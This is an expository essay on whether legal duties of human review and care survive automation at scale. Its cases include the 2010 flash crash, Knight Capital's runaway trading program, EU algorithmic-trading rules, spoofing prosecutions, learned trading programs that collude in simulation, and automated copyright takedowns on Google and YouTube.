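| Time for each case | 14.4 minutes | 8.6 seconds |
| Reviewers needed for 14.4 minutes a case | 40 | 4,000 |
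| Error rate | 2% | 1% |
| Wrong decisions a day | 20 | 1,000 |

Suppose a legal duty requires a person to review every case an office decides. Before the office installs software that drafts decisions, the reviewer can read the file and perhaps telephone someone. Afterward, the number of cases grows a hundredfold, and the reviewer has time only to read a name and press a button. The wording of the duty has not changed, and the office can still truthfully report that a person looked at every case.

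The office could hire 3,960 more reviewers. Whether that is reasonable depends on what is at stake, but it is possible, so "we have too many cases" may only mean that the office would prefer not to pay. Speed is harder to overcome with money. If each decision had to take effect within a second, 4,000 reviewers would be no more use than forty. The office would have to check the software's design beforehand or review decisions afterwards, when people complain.

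In the last two rows, the software makes half as many mistakes per case, but the number of people it wrongs rises fiftyfold. Whether that is worse depends on where the extra 99,000 cases came from. If they were already waiting, say as applications for a disability benefit, the software is a clear improvement, because deciding all 100,000 cases at the old error rate would have produced 2,000 wrong decisions, and leaving the extra cases undecided might have hurt even more people. If the extra cases exist only because the software made them easier to open, for example by accusing people of fraud who would never have come under suspicion, then the office wrongs 980 more people a day. A company that quotes only its error rate, or a critic who quotes only the number of victims, leaves out where the extra cases came from.

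Very rare mistakes also become routine at large scale. McKenna and Hartzog draw on a software engineering study of extremely large systems, where even operations that almost never fail are bound to produce errors because they are repeated so often. A mistake that happens once in a million decisions would occur about once every three years at the smaller office and every ten days at the larger one. Anyone making that many decisions will get some cases wrong, so a duty to get every case right tends to become, openly or not, a duty to run a good process.

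### What reasonable care can absorb

Supporters of existing law have a good reply to much of this, which is that standards adjust. A duty of reasonable care has no fixed number of minutes in it. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, gave the best-known account of how the adjustment works. A barge carrying flour had broken loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away, and sank. To decide whether the owner had been careless, Judge Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. In symbols, leaving out the precaution is careless if

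B < P × L

where B is the burden, P the probability and L the loss. In practice, P is the amount by which the precaution would lower the risk.

Suppose the office pays reviewers $30 an hour, so a 14.4-minute review costs $7.20. If a full review would prevent one mistake in every 200 cases, and a mistake costs its victim $2,000, the review saves $10 per case on average, and skipping it is careless. With 1,000 cases a day, the office must spend $7,200 to prevent losses of $10,000. With 100,000 cases, it must spend $720,000 to prevent losses of $1 million. Both amounts grow by the same factor, so a judge who applies the formula should not accept the larger volume as an excuse. The office has to hire the reviewers or take fewer cases.

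When a precaution costs the same regardless of the number of cases, the formula becomes stricter as that number grows. Suppose a $50,000 test would remove a flaw affecting one case in 10,000. For an office that handles 1,000 cases a day and expects to use the software for six months, the test would prevent about $36,000 in harm, so the formula would let the office skip it. At 100,000 cases a day, the test would prevent more harm than it costs in less than three days. For harm of the same kind, the old standard can therefore take account of scale well without any change in the law, at least on paper. In practice, judges and juries seldom have figures like these and rarely do the calculation.

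However, the formula applies only to how carefully someone does an activity, not to whether or how much they should do it. *Negligence and Insufficient Activity*, an article on accident law, uses driving as an example. A court will ask whether a driver was speeding, but not whether the trip was worth making or whether he drove too many miles. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, had explained the consequence in *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* (1980). Someone who takes reasonable care doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen, so he ignores them when deciding how much of the activity to do. He continues until doing a little more would no longer benefit him, which is more than is best for society as a whole.

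Suppose that, even after every worthwhile review, one in 200 of the office's decisions is still wrong, and that these errors cost outsiders an average of $10 per case. If the office earns $4 per case, it will take on 100,000 cases a day, and the people it wrongs will lose $1 million a day even though it breaches no duty. Strict liability would change the office's behaviour by making it pay the $10 itself. But American courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2019) criticises the requirement that an activity be uncommon, because it exempts dangerous activities such as hunting, construction and the transmission of natural gas. The requirement would also be awkward for AI, since a system would become less likely to attract strict liability as more people used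 it.

The formula also fails to account for new kinds of harm. When employers share the same hiring software, one employer's rejection does an applicant little harm, because in principle she can apply elsewhere. She is harmed because every other employer uses it too, and no single defendant caused that. Sometimes the duty even narrows because the harm is so large. American courts usually reject claims for financial loss that does not follow from injury or property damage, partly because they fear unlimited liability. McKenna and Hartzog write that if someone's conduct harms enough people, the legal system is "inclined to deny liability altogether".

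### Machines that check

Software can also do the checking. Before the office had software, it might have examined a sample of its finished decisions, and most mistakes would have gone unnoticed. A program can compare the dates, names and amounts in all 100,000 cases every day without fatigue, and it can keep a record of what it did.

Such checks can give the human reviewers more time for each case. If a program picks out the 1,000 most doubtful cases a day, the 40 reviewers again have 14.4 minutes for each. If those cases include 600 of the day's 1,000 wrong decisions and the reviewers correct them all, 400 remain. That is an error rate of 0.4%, a fifth of what it was when people decided every case, but 20 times as many people are wronged as before, in cases that nobody looked at. A duty that required a person to consider each case would forbid this arrangement, even though the arrangement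 might well protect people better than 8.6 seconds of review per case. The arrangement would work only if the program recognised doubtful cases and the reviewers caught its mistakes, and both would need to be tested.

Cheaper checks should also raise the standard of care. If a program can check a case for one cent, the burden in Hand's formula is almost zero, and skipping the check soon becomes careless. A check that prevented only one mistake in 2,000 cases would be worth making whenever a mistake costs more than $20. A rule that fixed the number of minutes for each case would not adjust as checks became cheaper.

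It is less certain how much cheaper taking care will become. In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) doubt that better tools alone will make lawyers' work cheaper. One plausible reason is that the other side has the tools too. If software lets one person check a claim in a minute and another produce a hundred claims in that minute, the person checking is no better off.

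### Four questions

It helps to ask four questions about whether an old legal duty still works for a new technology, because a law can do well on one and badly on another.

1. Do the rule's words still cover the conduct? Pricing programs may keep prices high without the agreement that competition law looks for. If the words do not reach the conduct, judges must stretch them or legislators must write new ones.
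2. Can anyone still perform the duty for each decision? At 8.6 seconds a case, people can go through the motions of a review and little more. The choice is then between more staff, fewer or slower decisions, and a duty about the system as a whole.
3. Does performing the duty still achieve its purpose? A court office may publish every file exactly as the law requires and still expose people whom the paper files kept obscure. Stricter compliance will not help them, because nobody has failed to comply.
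4. Can anyone still find a breach and remedy it? Victims may not know that a machine made the decision, or may each lose too little to sue, and the harm may be over before a court can act. Records, inspections and a power to stop the system may then be worth more than another right to complain.

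## Did market law need new rules when trading outran human reaction?

Financial regulators faced the problem of speed early. In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides at least one feature of an order, such as its timing, price or size. High-frequency trading is algorithmic trading in which a firm trades very many times a day and holds each position briefly. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, concluded in the *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) that algorithmic trading had improved markets by many measures in normal conditions, but that some types may make periods of stress worse.

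Traders were already barred from manipulating prices, and brokers already had to supervise their business properly. Neither of these old duties depends on how an order reaches the market, and Chesterman notes that in theory an algorithm is subject to the same rules as the human broker who sets it running. But supervision developed in trading rooms where a manager could overhear a strange order and ask about it. That is harder when a program can send thousands of orders before a manager notices.

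### The crash of 6 May 2010

The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. In May 2010 each contract was worth about $50,000. Staff of the SEC and of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, released the official account of the crash on 30 September 2010, one of three documents in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. In Eastern time, it went as follows:

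1. At 2:32 p.m., on a day when prices were already jumpy and buyers scarce, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a fall. Its algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".
2. High-frequency firms were among the first buyers. They do not keep large positions, so they soon sold the contracts again, often to each other.
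3. Other traders bought the cheapened futures and sold the matching shares, which carried the fall into the stock market.
4. By 2:45:28 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 were left, under 1% of the level at the start of the day.
5. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-mini trades, stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.
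6. Many individual shares went on falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40.
7. By 3:08 most prices were back near their earlier level.

A human seller would probably have noticed the feedback in the second step. The algorithm sells 9% of the previous minute's volume, so after a minute in which 30,000 contracts change hands, it sells 2,700. If high-frequency firms then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 60,000, the algorithm sells 5,400, although no new investor has arrived to buy them. According to the official account, high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts in the last seconds before the pause and added only about 200 to their holdings. Within the previous year, the mutual fund company had taken more than five hours to sell a similar quantity, partly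 by hand and partly with programs that took account of price.

It's hard to say who broke a duty. Selling futures to protect a portfolio is lawful. The choice of algorithm looks careless in hindsight, but the damage depended on how other firms' programs would respond, which the seller could not see. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined the E-mini trades of that day and the three before it, account by account, and found that high-frequency firms did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. All the short-term intermediaries together never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, while the seller had 75,000 to sell. The E-mini market does not legally oblige intermediaries to keep buying.

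In the stock market, firms called market makers had to keep offering to buy and sell. Some met this requirement with "stub quotes", placeholder prices as low as a cent or as high as $100,000, which they never expected anyone to accept. When the real buyers disappeared, only the stub quotes were left, and shares in the consulting company Accenture sold for one cent.

### Why five seconds were enough

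The exchange's safeguard, Stop Logic, was meant to prevent a chain reaction among investors who leave instructions to sell if a price falls to a certain level. Each such sale can push the price down to the next investor's level. If the exchange's computer found that the waiting orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points, it suspended trades. People and programs could still enter, change or cancel orders during the suspension, and the exchange then reopened with an auction, as it does each morning. CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, said the pause gave traders time to put buy orders back.

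No law about algorithms required Stop Logic. The exchange had decided in advance what counted as too fast, so nobody had to judge whether the fall was justified. The pause seems to be the strongest evidence from the crash that speed itself was part of the problem, because it changed nothing except to give everyone five seconds to respond. The evidence isn't conclusive, since low prices might have attracted buyers at about that point anyway.

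A pause on one exchange did little to steady trading on others. The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in Accenture, Procter & Gamble and 3M, but brokers' systems sent the orders to other exchanges with fewer buyers. CME Group pointed out that these shares kept falling while its futures were already recovering.

Afterwards the exchanges cancelled trades that were more than 60% away from the earlier price. An investor whose shares sold for a tenth of their value got them back, while one who sold at half price had to bear the loss. Traders had not known the cutoff beforehand, which discouraged buying in a falling market because the exchange might later cancel the purchase. CME Group asked for uniform standards known in advance.

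### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong on 1 August 2012. Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight updated the program to join a new scheme at the New York Stock Exchange, but a technician failed to install the new code on one of its eight servers. That server still held a function called "Power Peg" that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code used the same signal that had once switched Power Peg on.

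Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere and did not retest Power Peg. So when 212 small customer orders reached the eighth server, Power Peg kept sending orders for each one without stopping. In 45 minutes Knight made four million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

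People at Knight had chances to stop the faulty trading. Before the market opened, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled", but nobody was expected to read them as warnings. Senior staff saw the position growing but could not tell where it came from. While orders were still going out, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made them behave like the faulty one.

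The SEC fined Knight $12 million. The loss had already pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). It was the first case under Rule 15c3-5, the "market access rule", which the SEC had adopted in November 2010, as the law firm WilmerHale noted in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. The rule binds brokers with direct access to exchanges. They must have:

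- controls, reasonably designed to work before an order reaches the market, that stop orders above preset credit or capital limits
- similar controls against mistaken orders, including those with an absurd price or size and those that look like duplicates
- written procedures and a written description of the controls
- a review of whether the controls work, at least once a year, and an annual certificate from the chief executive

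Knight failed on every item. It had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but the limit was not connected to the program that sent the orders. Its main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, gave no alerts, did not display the limits and lagged when volumes were high. The chief executive had certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that it complied.

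### Why a general duty was too little

Under the old law, Knight would clearly have breached a general duty of care. A second technician could have checked the eighth server in minutes, and no judge weighing that effort against the risk would have excused the failure to check. The weakness of the old law was that it assigned blame after the event, and by then 45 minutes of trading had moved the prices of dozens of stocks that other people were buying and selling.

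Knight bore its own $460 million loss, so it already had the incentive that strict liability is supposed to create, and it was still careless. Competition probably makes such carelessness more common. Checking an order takes time, and when customers choose brokers for their speed, the broker who checks least has an advantage. A rule that requires every broker to make the same checks removes most of that advantage.

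But the market access rule had been in force for more than a year when Knight failed, so a specific rule did not prevent the disaster either. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and judged them adequate. The SEC found that the reviewers had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what was missing. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on leftover test data, and had fixed only that fault. A defender of general standards could rightly say that a firm with this attitude will mishandle any rule, but the specific rule made the SEC's case much simpler. The Commission could point to a required control that did not exist, without arguing about what a careful broker would have done.

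The SEC's rule does not mention algorithms and applies both to orders that customers type by hand and to orders that programs generate. In practice, only software can check each of several million orders before it reaches the market. The SEC kept the old idea of checking every order but relied on machines to do it.

Regulators also now require market makers to keep their quotes within a reasonable range of the current price, which ended stub quotes. They introduced price bands too, which prevent trades too far from a share's average price over the previous five minutes. SIFMA (2020), an American trade association for securities firms, gives the permitted distance as 5%, 10% or 20% for most shares, with wider limits for very cheap ones. If a share in the 5% group has averaged $100, nobody can buy or sell it above $105 or below $95, however the order was made.

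### The European approach

European legislators wrote rules specifically for algorithmic trading. Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main directive on investment markets, has applied to firms that engage in it since 2018. A detailed regulation, RTS 6, requires these firms to test algorithms before use and after any material change, monitor them while they run, and have a "kill function" that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once. They must also block orders outside set limits on price, value, volume and number of messages. The European Commission adopted separate requirements for exchanges whose systems allow algorithmic trading.

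| Measure | What it covers | Does it bind an order typed and managed by hand? |
|---|---|---|
| US market access rule | Orders through a broker with direct access to an exchange | Yes |
| US price bands | Trades in listed shares | Yes |
| US limits on market makers' quotes | Quotes, however produced | Yes |
| EU Article 17 and RTS 6 | Firms whose software sets any feature of an order | No |

A law that names a technology needs a definition, and firms have reasons to argue that they fall outside it. MiFID II refers to trading with "limited or no human intervention", so a firm might claim that it does not trade algorithmically because a person approves each order. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, rejected this argument in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). Under the briefing, trading is algorithmic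 if a program chose the price or size, even if a person approved the order. A program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity falls outside the definition, provided that no algorithm carries out the trade.

ESMA observes that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception. The European rule therefore covers almost the whole industry, even though legislators wrote it for one method of trading.

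ESMA says that firms that trade without algorithms are not directly subject to RTS 6, but it still expects them to have controls against mistaken orders, such as price limits and maximum order sizes. It derives this from older general duties to take reasonable steps to keep services running and to manage risk. This supports the view that existing law is enough, because a regulator has read a broad standard as requiring quite specific precautions. The evidence is limited, though, because ESMA could borrow the list of precautions from the detailed rules, and a broad standard alone might not have produced one. ESMA's briefing is also not binding.

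### The rule that American regulators dropped

After the 2010 crash, a joint advisory committee told the CFTC that it "strongly" favoured supervision rules like the SEC's for firms that pass algorithmic orders to futures exchanges. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that trading firms would have had to show how their programs would behave in volatile markets.

In 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT). It would have required risk controls, testing and monitoring at several levels, and made some trading firms register with the agency for the first time. The most disputed part would have let officials inspect a firm's source code without a subpoena. Trading firms, which regard their code as their most valuable secret, objected strongly. A revised version in 2016 did not satisfy them. In 2020 the CFTC withdrew the proposal and adopted three short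 principles for exchanges. An exchange must have rules to prevent and limit disruptions from electronic trading, must put all electronic orders through risk controls, and must tell the CFTC about serious disruptions.

The CFTC had a reasonable case. Exchanges and traders had built many of the controls in the meantime, and a detailed regulation would have frozen them as they were in 2015. An exchange had invented Stop Logic, for example. The principles also suit futures better than they would shares. All E-mini trading takes place on one exchange, which can stop it, whereas an order for Accenture shares could go elsewhere.

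The withdrawal leaves a gap in responsibility because the principles bind the exchange, which sees only the orders that arrive. It cannot tell whether a firm failed to test its program or left unused code on a server, the kinds of mistakes Knight made. An exchange may require its members to test, but the CFTC lets it decide how much to demand of these fee-paying customers.

### Citigroup's sale of 2 May 2022

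Citigroup's London trading company made a very large mistake when Britain already had the newer rules, so the case is a fair test of them. According to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, 2024), which supervises the conduct of British financial firms, a trader meant to sell a collection of shares worth $58 million but made a typing error that created an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it, and the other $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it in portions over the rest of the day. The trader cancelled the order after $1.4 billion of shares had been sold, and some European indices fell sharply for a few minutes.

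The controls helped keep all but less than half of 1% of the mistaken order out of the market, but the $1.4 billion that got through was still 24 times what the trader intended. Citigroup had no "hard block", a limit that the trader can't override, to reject the whole order. The trader could dismiss the pop-up warning without scrolling down to read all the alerts, and the staff who monitored trades reacted too slowly. The algorithm's slow pace also helped, because it left a person time to notice the mistake. The mutual fund's program in 2010 had no such feature.

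The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks, fined it £33.9 million. The failings lasted from April 2018 to May 2022, according to Financial Institutions News's *FCA and PRA fine £60m for failures in trading systems and controls* (2024). The FCA relied on two general principles, which require firms to act with skill and care and to control their affairs responsibly, and on a rule specifically for algorithmic trading. The law firm CMS's summary, *FCA/PRA*, adds that the PRA also found breaches of its own algorithmic trading rules.

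So the general principles covered the case, and the FCA could perhaps have punished Citigroup under those alone. The specific rules add an expectation that firms can check their controls against before anything goes wrong. Even so, a four-year failure at one of the world's largest banks suggests that regulators had not been checking very closely. In 2024 ESMA and national regulators jointly reviewed pre-trade controls, as a follow-up to what ESMA calls the 2022 flash crash in the Nordic countries. They found that most firms had the controls, but that practice varied and was not always sound. ESMA now describes in detail how a hard block should work, and says traders must not get around one by splitting a blocked order. It also expects firms to add up the small orders an algorithm sends and compare the total with the original order, which is the check that Knight had disabled.

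### Traders who mean to deceive

Carelessness does not require a guilty mind, but in American law manipulation generally does. Spoofing is the clearest example in fast markets. Suppose a contract trades at $100 and a trader places a small order to buy ten at $99, then large sell orders that he plans to cancel. Other traders' programs respond to the apparent rise in supply by lowering their prices. Once someone sells to him at $99, he cancels the large orders and repeats the trick in the other direction. Traders tried this long before computers, but a program can do it in a fraction of a second and cancel the false orders before anyone accepts them.

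In 2010 Congress banned spoofing in futures markets, defining it as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. The definition names no technology, so it would also cover spoofing on a trading floor. Honest traders cancel orders constantly, often within a second, so the offence depends on whether the trader already intended to cancel when placing the order.

In 2015, Michael Coscia, the owner of a small trading firm, became the first person a jury convicted of spoofing. He had commissioned software that placed large orders and withdrew them almost at once, and he made about $1.4 million in less than three months of 2011. His programmer testified that the large orders were meant as decoys. Coscia argued that the law was too vague to tell him what it prohibited, but an appeals court disagreed in 2017 and upheld his three-year prison sentence. His use of software made his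 intention easier to prove, because he had to explain the plan to a programmer.

### Traders who do not mean anything

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, the economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which several well-informed traders were programs that learned by reinforcement. Each program tried different trades, recorded the profits and repeated the profitable ones. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. They still earned profits above the competitive level, because they traded less aggressively on their information than rivals normally would.

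The programs reached this result in two ways. Where there was little random trading by others, they learned to hold back and to punish any program that didn't. If the price moved as though one of them had stopped holding back, they all traded hard for a while, which made doing so unprofitable. Where there was a lot of random trading, they could not detect a rival's behaviour and so could not punish it. Bad luck early in training taught them that bold trades lose money, and they stopped trying them. Because all the programs had the same bias, they all traded cautiously and profited. In both cases prices reflected less of what the traders knew, and other investors got worse terms.

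The law barely addresses either case. American competition law requires an agreement, as it does for the pricing software that worried Chesterman, and the law on manipulation requires intent. The punishment strategy resembles a cartel, and an investigator might find traces of it in the trading data. The other case involves no strategy, only a flaw that several programs share. The simulation used simple programs in an artificial market, so it does not show that firms are colluding this way now, but it does show that the harm can occur without the state of mind that the law requires.

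Dou and Goldstein have since extended this idea. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes their work on how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. A person who did this deliberately would risk prosecution.

One response is to define the offence by its effect. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation already does this to some extent by covering orders likely to give a false signal about a price, even if the trader did not intend it, unless the trader had a legitimate reason and followed accepted practice. Another is to hold the firm responsible for testing and monitoring the program, as the rules on faulty orders do. This avoids having to decide what a program intended, but a firm testing its own program may see nothing wrong, since the excess profit appears only when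 several firms' programs trade together.

### AI under rules written for algorithms

In August 2025 the FCA published a review of algorithmic trading controls at several firms. Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* described supervision as moving from asking whether firms have controls to asking "can you prove they work?" ESMA's briefing followed in February 2026.

MiFID II and RTS 6 do not mention AI, as the law firm Macfarlanes noted in *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, but ESMA has applied them to it. A machine-learning trading system sets prices and quantities, so it is an algorithm under the existing definition. ESMA expects firms to cover AI in their annual self-assessment. It treats retraining a model as a change that may call for new tests, and it warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large one that nobody tested. The EU's AI Act adds little here, because its list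 of high-risk uses does not include algorithmic trading, though the Commission reviews the list every year.

The hardest requirement is an old one in RTS 6, that compliance staff have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. ESMA concludes that the algorithms should be explainable and that the firm must be able to say how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. A firm can explain a program with a fixed list of instructions by reading it. A detailed explanation of a large learned model may be impossible, and supervisors will then have to either accept a loose explanation or keep such models out of trading, but the briefing does not specify which.

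Sarah Breeden, deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned that AI agents could make markets more volatile if they all react in the same way, and that new regulation may be necessary (Constantin 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, also raised the risk of collusive behaviour (Jakubowski 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Traders expect fully autonomous agents to be "a long way off" (St. Clair 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). They have an obvious interest in that being true, and Breeden's concern would arise well before people left trading altogether.

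### How the old duties fared

The requirement of careful supervision has fit automated trading better than the ban on manipulation has. Nobody had to stretch the idea of careful supervision to cover Knight or Citigroup. The ban on manipulation covered Coscia under a new definition, and it does not obviously cover programs that learn to hold back together.

Firms can check every order at almost any volume, which is unusual for a duty that applies case by case. This is possible because regulators and firms reduced the check to numerical limits, such as a maximum price, size or total, that a computer can compare with an order in microseconds. Supervisors once judged more broadly whether an order made sense. People now make that judgement when they design and test the system, and in the few hard cases that reach them.

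Market law has long aimed to keep markets orderly, but firms that each follow the rules can still disrupt the market through how they react to one another. A limit on each broker's orders would not have prevented the 2010 crash if every order was within its limit. Price bands and trading pauses deal with this problem better because they apply to the whole market.

A breach can take far longer to detect than to commit. Regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation of the 36-minute flash crash of 2010, and it did not mention Navinder Sarao, a London trader. American prosecutors did not charge him until 2015, when they accused him of spoofing the E-mini futures market, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year, but how much he contributed to the crash is still in dispute. Fines can't undo a crash, so regulators were right to put so much of their effort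 into controls that apply before a trade.

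## Can a platform judge each case when it handles millions of takedowns?

A computer can check a share order against a price limit because the limit is a number. Copyright infringement is harder to check because it can depend on why somebody made a video, and a program that recognises the song on the soundtrack may not be able to distinguish a parody or a review from a pirated copy. American law has nevertheless relied since 1998 on complaints about particular pieces of content, and software now sends most of those complaints.

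### Notice, removal and counter-notice

Congress added section 512 to the US copyright statute in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. A company that stores other people's content, such as YouTube, need not monitor what its users post, and it does not owe damages for their infringements as long as it deals properly with complaints. The procedure has four steps:

1. The copyright owner or an agent sends a notice that identifies the work and the infringing material. The sender states a good-faith belief that neither the owner nor the law has authorised the use.
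2. The company removes the material "expeditiously" and tells the user.
3. The user may send a counter-notice, stating a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake.
4. The company puts the material back after 10 to 14 business days, unless the owner has gone to court.

The text implies that somebody has considered the particular work, because it's hard to hold an honest belief about one use of a song without looking at that use. But Congress allowed a single notice to cover many works on one site by giving a representative list.

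The sender of a takedown notice swears under penalty of perjury only to having authority to act for the owner. A user who contests the notice must swear to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* explains that the user must also provide a name, address and telephone number and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. Someone who posted a 20-second clip may reasonably decide that contesting its removal isn't worth the risk.

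The company has little reason to doubt a notice either. Suppose that ignoring a valid notice would cost it $1,000 on average in legal risk, and that removing a lawful video would cost it $1 in lost advertising and goodwill. It would then save money by removing any video with more than about a one in a thousand chance of infringing.

Early on, people could have read the notices. CREATe, a copyright research centre in Glasgow, cites a 2006 study that found Google had received only 734 notices since March 2002. In 2025 copyright owners reported more than five billion web addresses to Google Search, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*. One notice can list many addresses, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But at one minute per address, checking them all would take nearly 40,000 people working six hours a day, every day of the year.

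More than three billion of the five billion reports came from one company, Link-Busters, which works for book publishers and mainly pursues sites that offer pirated books. TorrentFreak says it has a good record because it keeps to a small group of sites. Other senders asked Google to remove links to Wikipedia, newspapers and government pages. Google usually notices such mistakes if the site is well known, but owners of obscure sites don't have that protection. Google removed about 54% of the reported addresses and took no action on 3%. Another 35% were not in its index, and Google put them on a list to keep them out of future results. Nobody at Google can have judged those pages, because its search engine had not yet found them.

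### A toddler and a Prince song

American law permits some unlicensed uses of a work as "fair use". A judge considers the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took and the effect on the market for it. A machine can easily measure only how much the user took, so it matters whether the sender of a notice has to consider fair use. The Ninth Circuit was the first American appeals court to decide this, in *Lenz v. Universal Music*.

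In February 2007 Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video of her young children dancing to Prince's "Let's Go Crazy". Universal, which managed Prince's rights, assigned an assistant in its legal department to search YouTube every day. He listed videos in which a Prince song was the focus, and included Lenz's in a notice with more than 200 others. His guidelines did not mention fair use. YouTube removed the video in June. Lenz's first counter-notice failed because she did not swear it properly, and the video returned in mid-July only after she found a lawyer who would work for free. She then sued under a clause of section 512 that makes people liable if they knowingly misrepresent that material is infringing.

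A person reviewed Lenz's video, so automation did not cause the mistake. He checked whether he could recognise the song, which is roughly what a matching program would have done.

In September 2015 the court held that the law authorises fair use, so the sender of a takedown notice must consider it before stating a belief that the law does not authorise the video. But the duty is weak, because a sender who considers fair use and honestly reaches an unreasonable conclusion is not liable.

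The judges also wrote that computer algorithms seemed "a valid and good faith middle ground" for handling so much content. Tushnet (2015), an American law professor, describes their example in the commentary *Lenz v. Universal Music Corp*. A program might be enough if it picked out only videos whose pictures and sound both matched the same copyrighted work, and which consisted almost entirely of that work. People would check the few remaining videos. This would have protected Lenz, because the pictures were her own. Tushnet points out that many programs flag a much wider range of videos.

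In March 2016 the same judges issued an amended opinion without the passage on algorithms. Internet and Technology Law's *The Dancing Baby Returns* lists two other statements they removed: that a sender's consideration of fair use "need not be searching or intensive", and that a good-faith belief does not require any investigation of the content. The blog infers that programs alone may not satisfy the duty, which is plausible, but the court did not decide it. In the amended opinion, the judges respond to complaints about the workload only by saying that a burden is no reason to reject the duty, citing an earlier case in which the Supreme Court had left a similar complaint to Congress.

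The parties settled in 2018, so no jury ever decided how much thought is enough. It also remains unclear what counts as a "belief". A company that sends ten million notices a day may believe that its program is right 99 times in 100, but it has no belief about any particular page. If a belief about the program is enough, the duty to consider each case has become a duty about the system as a whole, though its wording hasn't changed. Otherwise, most bulk senders break the law every day. Judge Milan Smith, who dissented in part, would have made the duty stricter. He argued that senders who know they have not considered fair use also know they have no basis for calling the material infringing.

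### How many notices are doubtful?

*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) is the best-known attempt to check takedown notice senders' work. It combined interviews with studies of actual notices. Its main sample was about 1,800 of the 108 million requests that Google Search received during six months of 2013, according to Copyright Evidence's *Karaganis and Urban (2015)*, a summary of an earlier article from the project.

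More than 28% of the requests were questionable, according to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"*. That figure includes 4.2% in which the material did not match the work the sender named. It also covers requests that described the material badly or ignored a possible fair use, so a questionable request was not necessarily wrong. But 4.2% of 108 million is about 4.5 million requests aimed at the wrong target. The sample came from one search engine over half a year, so the percentages may not hold for other services or for today's software.

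Urban and colleagues blamed both "bots" and humans for the doubtful notices. Big entertainment companies, the heaviest users of automation, mostly pursued large-scale and obvious piracy, according to Copyright Evidence's *Urban, Schofield and Karaganis (2017b)*. YouTube's later figures also suggest that people aren't reliably more careful than machines. In 2024 uploaders disputed 1.13% of manual claims and 0.54% of automated ones, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. But the rate for manual claims may be higher because people get the harder cases, while software handles the exact copies.

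### Two and a half billion claims

Most copyright enforcement on YouTube now begins with Content ID, the company's own system, rather than a section 512 notice. Content ID compares each upload with reference files from copyright owners, who decide in advance what happens to a matching video. According to YouTube's *Copyright*, they can block the video, run advertising on it or just track its viewing figures. They choose advertising for over 90% of claims.

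TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports that the 4,454 copyright owners who used Content ID made 2,502,941,368 claims, which was 99.48% of all copyright actions on the site. Uploaders disputed 12.8 million of them, or 0.51%, and won 67% of those disputes. Only 10,698 claims reached the stage where the owner had to sue to prevail, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit.

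YouTube published a more detailed breakdown for the second half of 2023:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Content ID claims | 1,016,137,305 |
| Disputes by uploaders | 4,180,335 |
| Disputes that uploaders lost | 1,405,147 |
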